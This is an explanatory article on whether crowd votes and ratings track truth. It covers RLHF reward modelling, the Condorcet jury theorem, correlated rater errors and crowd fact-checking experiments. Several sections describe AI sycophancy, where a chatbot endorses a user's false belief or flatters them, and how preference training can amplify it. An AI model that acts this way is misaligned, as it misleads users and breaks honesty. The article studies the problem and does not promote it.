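# Does crowd approval track truth, and what does that mean for AI trained on human preferences?

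## How votes and ratings become a training signal for AI

Crowd approval is the combined votes, ratings or choices of many people about which items they like or find better. Websites use it to rank posts, products and answers. AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by rewarding the kinds of answer that people pick. Readers and engineers tend to treat a high score as a sign of quality, which for a factual question includes accuracy. How closely approval tracks accuracy is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the approval came about.

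Suppose a user tells a chatbot that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis, and asks for a comment. One answer politely explains that this is a common misconception. Another warmly agrees, praises the user for looking after their joints, and adds a plausible paragraph about cartilage wearing down. Suppose also that five people read both answers and three vote for the one that agrees. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about knuckles, paired an answer correcting each with an answer endorsing it, and asked five crowd workers to choose between them.

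The three votes may record liking, perhaps because the warm answer was more pleasant to read, better written or longer. They may instead record an accuracy judgment, which is a rater's belief about whether something is true. In that case, the three voters think that cracking your knuckles does lead to arthritis. Whether the answer is accurate doesn't depend on the voters, and establishing it requires checking the answer against the ground truth, an independent standard of correctness such as an answer key or the verdicts of experts. A voter may know that the warm answer is wrong and still prefer it, or believe all of it and dislike its tone, and the vote alone doesn't show what the voter liked or believed.

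In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes preferences as what engineers use when a task has no right answer, such as choosing the better of two poems about a goldfish. The problem is that people use the same buttons to rate medical claims, which can be right or wrong.

### Kinds of feedback

People give approval in several formats, and each format has its own customary arithmetic.

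| Kind of feedback | What one person records | Usual way of combining it |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote or like | A mark in favour of one item, on some sites also a mark against | Total, or votes for minus votes against |
| Star rating | A number, commonly 1 to 5, for one item | Average |
| Thumbs up or down | One positive or negative mark on a single AI answer | Share of positive marks |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better, sometimes with a tie allowed | Win rate, or a score fitted to many choices |
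| Ranking | An order for several answers | Split into pairs, then treated as pairwise choices |

The formula a site uses to combine votes can change which item ranks higher. Suppose one item has 40 votes for and 10 against, and another has 5 for and none against. The first ranks higher if the site subtracts votes against from votes for (30 to 5), but the second ranks higher if the site compares the share of votes in favor (80% to 100%).

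In paid annotation, a company hires people, gives them written instructions and assigns them items to judge, whereas website visitors choose which of the items they come across to vote on. Annotators usually compare answers, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that engineers commonly reduce these grades to a plain win or loss before training. The resulting records of which of two or more AI answers a person chose are called preference data. Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. This matters for factual questions, because every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

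### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model is trained on preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3.

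OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a base policy, which is how likely the model is, before preference training, to give each possible reply to a prompt.

Next, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, each showing which of two answers the contractor preferred. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

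The step from choices to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that sets the chance of winning by the difference in scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives this from a simpler idea. Each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Each strength is then written as e raised to the item's score, so the score can be any number, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network.

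The formula can be inverted to turn a win rate into a difference in scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 62 of 100 voters choose the answer that endorses the belief about knuckles, the odds are 62 to 38, and that answer's score is higher by ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 points. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 73% win rate gives a difference of about one point.

To fit the reward model, engineers adjust it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair they minimise the quantity

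$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

which is small when the chosen answer already has much the higher score and large when the order is wrong. With 62 choices one way and 38 the other, the best fit for that pair taken alone is again a difference of 0.49. Nothing in the calculation depends on why the 62 people chose as they did.

In this scheme, only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so no particular score means "true", and one of several false answers still gets the highest score. The formula also places all the answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C about 73% of the time, regardless of how people would choose between A and C directly. A score difference of 0.49, which corresponds to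 a 62% win rate, can come from 62 convinced supporters and 38 convinced opponents, or from a hundred people who are all nearly undecided.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People do not vote at this point. The reward model stands in for them, many thousands of times over. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as

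$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_base is the base policy. The first term is the average reward, and the second penalizes moving far from the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match, and it grows when the trained model often gives answers that the base policy would hardly ever give.

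The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Engineers fitted it to comparisons among a limited range of answers, so its scores may be badly off for text outside that range. The number β sets the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes answers toward higher reward. More pressure can amplify a small bias in the labels. (Ouyang and colleagues attach β to the penalty, so in their notation a larger value means less pressure.) Engineers can also apply pressure without further training by using best-of-N sampling, in which they draw N answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest reward. A larger N increases the pressure, as a larger β does.

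Practice varies from this textbook form. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, combines fitting the reward model and training the language model into one step, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) explains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as closer to a continuing process than a single algorithm, because production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

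Human approval can be just one part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers when choosing reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For an April 2025 update of its model GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to these signals. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or code that must pass a test, engineers can use a verifiable reward instead of votes. The belief about knuckles is harder to check this way, as are most things people ask chatbots about.

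### Sycophancy and honest agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. Shapira and colleagues measure it on factual matters by scoring each answer 1 if it endorses the user's stance and 0 if it does not, whether or not the stance is true. They then average the scores over only the prompts where the user's stated or implied belief is false. For example, a user who asks why so-called experts lie about something implies that they do lie.

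This count excludes agreement with a correct user because there was nothing to correct. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, illustrate the distinction with 18 − 12. If the user believes the answer is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, but if the user believes it is 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. Both replies repeat the user's answer, so telling them apart requires knowing the correct one. A test that counted every agreement as a fault would favour models that contradict users who are right.

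Researchers also need to separate ignorance from deference. A model that gets 18 − 12 wrong when nobody has offered an opinion has simply failed at arithmetic. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore keep only the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They label praise separately, since "You are brilliant" can come before either a right or a wrong answer.

Some definitions of sycophancy cover more than factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses the word for any case where affirming the user displaces independent judgment, including groundless praise and going along with a doubtful premise. Politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy do not count by themselves, so the polite correction in the knuckle case is not sycophantic.

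There is disagreement about how to judge a model that changes its answer to agree with someone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the change is justified if the evidence available when the model answered supported it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. On their view, a model can be at fault for giving way to a user who offered no support, even if the user happened to be right, and it can be blameless for following a credible source that happened to be wrong. This seems the better standard for reasonable behaviour, but testing whether approval tracks truth requires comparing votes with correct answers.

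### Four questions to ask of any study

A finding that 62% of people preferred an answer means little unless we know what the raters were asked, what they could know, whether they judged independently, and what the ground truth was.

The wording of the question determines which of the three quantities a vote can measure. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers saw the prompt and the answers and had to say which was better, with no mention of truth. OpenAI's contractors had fuller instructions, which changed with the purpose. They put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even when the wording is fixed, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Their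 disagreement then looks like a difference in values when it is a difference in interpretation. According to the same paper, some raters may have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it.

What raters can know depends on their expertise, time and access to sources. Sharma and colleagues told their workers not to check facts elsewhere, so the votes show what non-experts can tell from the text alone. The workers were also not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. On a live chatbot, the person pressing thumbs up is often the one the chatbot has just agreed with, so a study that leaves that person out may miss part of the effect of agreement on ratings.

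Someone who sees that a comment already has 300 upvotes judges it less independently than someone who rates it blind. But hiding earlier votes does not guarantee independence, because five people who vote in separate rooms may all have heard the same warning from their parents about cracking their knuckles. That would be a shared bias, an error that many raters make in the same direction, so adding raters does not remove it.

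The ground truth can be weak as well. One of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used is that if the sum of two numbers is even, both numbers must be even, which 3 + 5 disproves. Another is that evidence strongly suggests moderate wine drinking is good for your health, which is harder to judge because it depends on how one reads a large medical literature. The researchers generated about half of their list with GPT-4, and one of them checked those items using web searches and GPT-4. They warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case a voter who correctly sided with the endorsing answer would be counted as wrong.

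## When majorities are right and when they are wrong

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about how often majorities are right when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance, greater than one half, of choosing the correct answer. It also assumes that voters are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares their votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

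For n voters, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 101 voters, this adds up the chances of getting exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101.

| Number of independent voters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
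| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column mirrors the left. To see why, suppose two people join a group with an odd number of voters. They can change the result only if a single vote separates the two sides and both newcomers vote with the losing side. We can treat such a group as a tie plus one deciding vote. Given that tie, the newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a correct one with probability p(1 − p)². At p = 0.55 these probabilities are 0.136 and 0.111, so the newcomers help more often than they hurt. At p = 0.45 the two values swap, and each additional pair makes the majority less likely to be right. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that the majority's chance of being right then falls towards zero exponentially as voters join.

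The arithmetic depends only on how often voters pick the true answer, so it applies equally when they choose the answer they like rather than the one they think is true. If 62% of people prefer the answer that endorses the belief about knuckles, then p is 38%. A panel of five independent voters picks the correction 28% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 1% of the time.

Whether p exceeds one half is therefore a factual question about the voters and the topic. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails for an arbitrary sequence of independent voters, unless their votes are weighted to reflect competence. Anyone who relies on the theorem needs evidence that the voters are competent.

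### Correlated errors

Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the raters always err together. If v is the variance of one rater's error, the variance of the average of n raters is

$$v\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use an equivalent formula for panels of AI judges. The second term shrinks as raters join, but the first stays where it is. Independent raters would have a variance of v divided by their number, so setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

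$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 101 raters and r = 0.1, the effective number of raters is 101/11, or about nine. A million raters would count as about ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges.

An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns the effective number into an accuracy:

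$$P(\text{majority correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p-\frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For 101 raters who are each right 55% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their judgments lowers the majority's accuracy from 84% to about 62%.

It takes a good deal of copying to produce even a small correlation between votes. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters and each voter copies with probability π, the correlation between two votes is π². A correlation of 0.1 therefore corresponds to copying the leader nearly a third of the time.

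Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Li and colleagues found that even 32 models amounted to about two votes.

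People did better. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But the study's answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people from the same pool, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The human figure might be lower if the labels were checked against an outside standard.

The effective number is also only a guide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a result by the economist Serguei Kaniovski that competence and pairwise correlation together don't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose that 101 voters, each right 55% of the time, judge independently on nine questions out of ten and all copy the same member of the group on the tenth. The correlation is again 0.1, but the majority is right about 81% of the time instead of 62%, because the dependence is concentrated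 in a few questions rather than spread across all of them.

Majority accuracy has a firmer limit when jurors' judgments are dependent because they share evidence. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene and every juror sees that same hair. In their model, each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. As the jury grows, the majority converges on the ideal reading, so its chance of being correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of five, no jury, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time in the long run.

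The crowd workers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who could not look anything up, were in a similar position. Hiring a thousand more under the same rule would have added more judgments based on much the same evidence.

### Averaged estimates

When people estimate a number instead of choosing an answer, the usual method is to average. An identity called the diversity prediction theorem, due to the social scientist Scott Page, relates the crowd's error to the errors of its members. If person i estimates $x_i$, the average is $\bar{x}$ and the true value is T, then

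$$(\bar{x}-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual estimates. The second is their diversity, or how far they spread around their own average.

Suppose three people estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 330 metres, at 300, 330 and 390 metres. Their average estimate is 340. Their squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The diversity of their estimates, meaning the average squared distance from 340, is 1,400. Subtracting the diversity from the average squared error leaves 100, which is the square of the crowd's 10-metre error. Because diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average individual's, though one person here did better than the crowd.

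If everyone guesses 60 metres higher, at 360, 390 and 450, the diversity is still 1,400, but the average individual error rises to 6,300 and the crowd misses by 70 metres. Averaging doesn't remove the 60 metres added to every guess. The correlation between raters doesn't reveal a constant error like this either, because it only measures whether errors rise and fall together from one question to the next.

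Diversity and individual error can't vary independently. Adding someone who makes wild guesses increases both. For this reason, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, warn against reading the identity as advice to recruit people who disagree.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also tested averaging on 15,455 forecasting contests from a long-running survey of professional economists. The average forecast missed by about 20%, a randomly chosen forecaster by about 22% and the best forecaster in each contest by about 15%. A typical contest had 35 participants. If their errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging should have cut the error to roughly a sixth of an individual's, so most of the error must have been shared. This is unsurprising in economics, where a recession can surprise every forecaster at once.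 Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that much of the reputation of wise crowds comes from people selectively retelling successes, such as the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was exactly right.

### A simple model of approval

The same reasoning applies to votes that mix accuracy with other qualities. Suppose that rater i's approval of answer j has three parts:

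$$A_{ij} = w\,t_j + a\,g_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and $g_j$ is how agreeable the answer is, for instance how warm it is or how well it fits what the reader already thinks. The weights $w$ and $a$ are how much raters care about truth and agreeableness, respectively. The term $e_{ij}$ is individual noise, such as the effect of a bad mood, a misclick or a dislike of bullet points. This noise averages zero and is independent across raters.

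Averaging over n raters gives

$$\bar{A}_j = w\,t_j + a\,g_j + \bar{e}_j$$

The typical size of the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so in a large crowd it all but vanishes. The agreeableness term is the same for everyone and remains in full. The crowd therefore prefers a false answer F to a true answer T when

$$a\,(g_F - g_T) > w$$

that is, when the false answer's advantage in agreeableness outweighs the value that raters place on truth.

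To put invented numbers on the knuckle example, say raters give an answer 2 points for being true and 1 point for each unit of agreeableness. The correction has 1 unit of agreeableness and the warm endorsement has 4, so on average the correction scores 3 points and the endorsement, which is false, scores 4. If the noise in one rater's comparison follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single rater prefers the false answer 58% of the time. The average of 101 raters favors the false answer 98% of the time. These raters do value truth, and the correction would have won by 5 points to 4 if its agreeableness had been 3.

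The model so far assumes that raters can tell which answer is true. To drop that assumption, replace $t_j$ with $b_j$, the average probability that raters give to the answer being true. The false answer now wins when

$$a\,(g_F-g_T) > w\,(b_T-b_F)$$

If raters think the correction is 60% likely to be true and the endorsement 40%, the correction gains only 0.4 points from truth instead of 2. If they find the endorsement more believable, they prefer it even when the two answers are equally agreeable. Persuading these raters to care more about truth (raising w) increases the false answer's lead, because they choose the answer they believe.

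Votes alone can't show how much weight raters give to truth and how much to agreeableness. Under the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about noise, the agreeable answer's 62% win rate over the truthful one corresponds to a 0.49-point difference. Raters could have given agreeableness 0.49 points and truth none, or agreeableness 2.49 points and truth 2. More votes would make the 0.49 estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

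### Crowds without full independence

Large crowds can be reliable under weaker assumptions than Condorcet's. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that they can still converge on the correct answer when voters influence one another. This requires, among other conditions, that voters are competent enough on average and that the average covariance between them (correlation before rescaling) becomes small as the crowd grows. For example, 1,001 voters in 91 groups of eleven, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, count as about 167 independent voters. Ten times as many groups would count as ten times as many independent voters. This effective number keeps growing with the crowd when influence stays within small groups, but it has a limit when one source influences everyone.

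The majority's accuracy also depends on the shape of the network. Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who had no information of their own and picked up opinions from committed campaigners and from each other. Networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly influenced their neighbours. In every simulated network, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than if voters had listened only to the campaigners.

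A large crowd can also reach the right answer when some voters copy a leader who is wrong. Suppose each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, with a 55% chance of being right. If the leader is wrong, the correct side gets 0.55(1 − π) of the votes and the wrong side gets 0.45(1 − π) + π. The correct side stays ahead as long as π is below 1/11, or about 9%, which matches the general threshold that Karge uses. Above that threshold, a very large crowd is right only when the leader is right.

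Following a leader can even make a majority more accurate, as Pivato notes in discussing work by the philosopher David Estlund. If voters are right only 45% of the time on their own, a large crowd voting independently will almost always be wrong. But if they copy a leader one time in five, and the leader is right 90% of the time, the correct side gets 56% of the votes whenever the leader is right. A large crowd is then right 90% of the time.

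Voters need not be equally competent either. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extends the theorem to independent voters whose average competence exceeds one half. How competence is distributed still matters in small groups. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares two three-person juries with an average competence of 70%. If all three jurors are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the majority is always right. Extra voters can also lower accuracy, from 90% to 79% when two people who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time.

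When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other option. The political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin showed this in a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If 40% of a crowd choose the correct answer, the crowd gets it right when the other votes split 30% and 30%, but gets it wrong when 45% choose the same wrong answer.

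The encyclopedia's preferred version of the theorem allows for questions that most people get wrong. It assumes that voters are independent once we account for everything that influences them jointly, and that they face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are then more reliable on average but never become infallible. Suppose that each voter is right 60% of the time on four questions out of five, and 40% of the time on the fifth. One voter is right 56% of the time overall, and a majority of 101 is right 79% of the time. But on the misleading questions, the majority is right only 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter. Researchers who test raters on popular misconceptions are using mostly misleading questions, so their results don't show how well crowds do on questions in general.

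## Experiments that ask crowds what is true

A fair test of crowds needs questions that weren't chosen because people often get them wrong. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) came close in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They asked nearly 100 undergraduates to find existing collections of questions on 50 topics and pick 20 at random from each. The topics included the populations of countries, the calories in a plate of food, dog breeds and whether an election news story was real. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 1,707 Americans gave about 510,000 answers. Participants earned a bonus for outperforming others, and a timer discouraged them from looking up answers.

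The researchers took the crowd's answer to be the most popular option on multiple-choice questions and the median on numerical ones. The crowd picked the right option 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its numerical answers were off by 22% on average.

On a single question, the crowd did only modestly better than its members. It ranked at the 60th percentile of individuals on multiple-choice questions and the 66th on numerical ones. The multiple-choice figure is low partly because of ties. If 70% of people choose the right option, the crowd ties with them and beats only the other 30%. The scoring places it in the middle of the tie, at the 65th percentile.

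Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd rose to about the 87th percentile, because few individuals did well consistently. It rose less on topics with real experts. On retail prices, where hardly anyone was consistently good, the crowd ranked 32 percentile points higher for the whole topic than for a typical question. On the populations of countries, it ranked only 13 points higher, because some people knew the subject and kept beating the crowd.

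Simoiu and colleagues also showed some participants the crowd's current answer before they gave their own. The crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 67%. When the first three people, who saw no earlier answers, happened to do badly, the crowd did not recover. The harm is less clear for numerical questions, where the crowd's rank fell from 66th to 63rd but its average error also fell, from 22% to 19%. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, found a similar effect when people chose the better of two answers to puzzles such as counting dots. People picked the first answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% when the researchers labelled it the most popular, a label they had assigned at random.

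### Trust in news sources

News is a harder test than judging the number of dots in a picture, because more people have a political stake in it. In 2018, Facebook planned to let readers rate the quality of news outlets. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea in two surveys of 1,010 and 970 Americans, published in 2019. Participants rated their trust in 60 outlets from 1 to 5. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, the outlets were 20 mainstream media organisations, 22 "hyperpartisan" sites with slanted coverage of real events, and 18 fake news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same outlets.

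Democrats and Republicans disagreed mainly about mainstream outlets. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average scores from one of the surveys. Democrats gave mainstream outlets 2.9 and Republicans gave them 2.3, while Democrats gave Fox News 2.4 and Republicans gave it 3.2. Both parties gave the hyperpartisan sites 1.8, and Democrats gave the fake news sites 1.9 and Republicans gave them 1.7. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the parties equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'.

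Facebook planned to count only the ratings of people who knew an outlet. In the surveys, excluding the other ratings made the crowd much worse at telling good sources from bad ones, because the people who know a fake news site are mostly the people who like it. Much of the crowd's success therefore came from people distrusting outlets they had never heard of. This distrust helps as long as unfamiliar outlets are mostly bad, but it also lowers the ratings of new outlets that report accurately.

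*Is trust a zero-sum game?* (2025) found the same ordering in more recent data, with a wider gap between the parties. Democrats and Republicans both trusted a mainstream source more than a counter-mainstream one in all three studies, but in the second study the difference was 3.2 points among Democrats and 0.7 among Republicans.

### Judging individual articles

Trust in an outlet is a poor guide to a particular article, since good outlets make mistakes and bad ones print some true stories. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual articles. Facebook supplied links that its systems had selected because they were popular, likely to be false, or about civic or health topics. The researchers randomly chose 207 of the links that had a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence.

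The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who each read the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles. Half also saw the publisher's name. Participants rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged. Three professional fact-checkers also rated all 207 articles, after researching each one online for up to 30 minutes.

The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating from eight laypeople, balanced between the parties and aware of each article's publisher, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Ratings from ten people cost about 90 cents per article.

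Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less encouraging result. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither). They sent the full articles to about 90 American adults and to professional fact-checkers, and collected every judgment within 72 hours of publication. For each of the 135 articles, they treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the ground truth. A single fact-checker agreed with the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds of ordinary people stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, against a fact-checker benchmark of 69.4% on the articles used to test them.

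*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) suggests three reasons for the difference: the articles in the study all came from low-quality sites, they were new, and participants read the whole text instead of the headline.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had people rate 368 articles from the two teams' collections, which let them check some of these explanations. They also found that part of the difference came from the scoring. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one colleague. An average is less erratic than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. If three fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 and use the scale similarly, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average correlates at only about 0.57 with each of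 them. When the crowd was scored in the same way as a fact-checker, it did slightly worse.

Chance may also have played a part. With 135 articles, a method that is right 65% of the time can score eight points higher or lower by chance. Resnick and colleagues point out that a difference like the one between Godel's crowds and a single fact-checker could arise even if both were equally accurate.

In their own experiment, 54 people in each of three conditions rated how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7. One group only read the article, another had to search for evidence before rating, and a third reviewed links that the searchers had found. Four experienced journalists rated the same articles after searching for evidence. The researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well its average rating predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the panel.

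| What the lay raters did | One rater's correlation with a journalist | Raters needed to match one journalist | Raters needed to match three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.46 | 7.7 | More than 54 |
| Reviewed links that others had found | 0.52 | 3.8 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 0.52 | 3.4 | 15.2 |

Individually, people who reviewed links did as well as people who searched. In large groups, the link reviewers did worse, although they agreed with each other more. This is probably because their errors were correlated, since the same page could mislead everyone who read the same links. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of searching, because having to search put people off. Only 28% of recruits assigned to search qualified for the main task, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the remaining searchers may have been unusually diligent.

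The choice of articles doesn't explain much of the disagreement between the first two studies. On the articles from low-quality sites that Godel and colleagues had analysed, both the laypeople and the journalists agreed less with a given journalist, and 19 or more laypeople still outperformed three journalists. Reading the full text probably doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Resnick's raters also had the full text and did well.

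Freshness remains a plausible explanation. Resnick's participants rated the articles weeks to months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections and follow-up reporting. Godel's participants often had no such material to find. But in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) found that crowd workers who had to supply evidence could still accurately judge very recent statements about COVID-19.

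Disagreement among experts limits all these results. Allen's three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and on 9% they gave three different ones. The crowd was right about 83% of the time on the articles where they were unanimous and 74% on the rest. Some of this disagreement is about degree. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two organisations almost always agreed on whether a statement was true, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. Scoring crowds on a fine scale therefore counts some differences of emphasis as errors.

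### Party loyalty and balanced crowds

People judge news more favourably when it suits their party, but truth can matter much more. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines. Half were true and the rest entirely false, and half favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. Among participants asked about accuracy, the share who called a headline accurate was 55.9 percentage points higher when it was true than when it was false, and 10.1 points higher when it suited their party than when it didn't.

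The articles in Allen's study were less clear-cut than those headlines, and Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. Resnick and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without research, three or four liberals matched one journalist, but 18 conservatives did not. When people searched for evidence, about two liberals or five to six conservatives were enough. As the researchers acknowledge, the liberals may have been more accurate, or the journalists may have shared their political leanings, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

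Searching also brought liberals and conservatives closer together on the political articles from Facebook, where the correlation between their average ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.81. On Godel's collection the correlation stayed at 0.83, so the effect may depend on what a search can find.

A balanced crowd cancels political bias only when the two sides err in opposite directions and by similar amounts. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale. If liberals give it 5 on average and conservatives give it 3, the balanced average is 4, which is correct. If they give it 5 and 6, the average is 5.5, and adding more raters from either side won't correct it.

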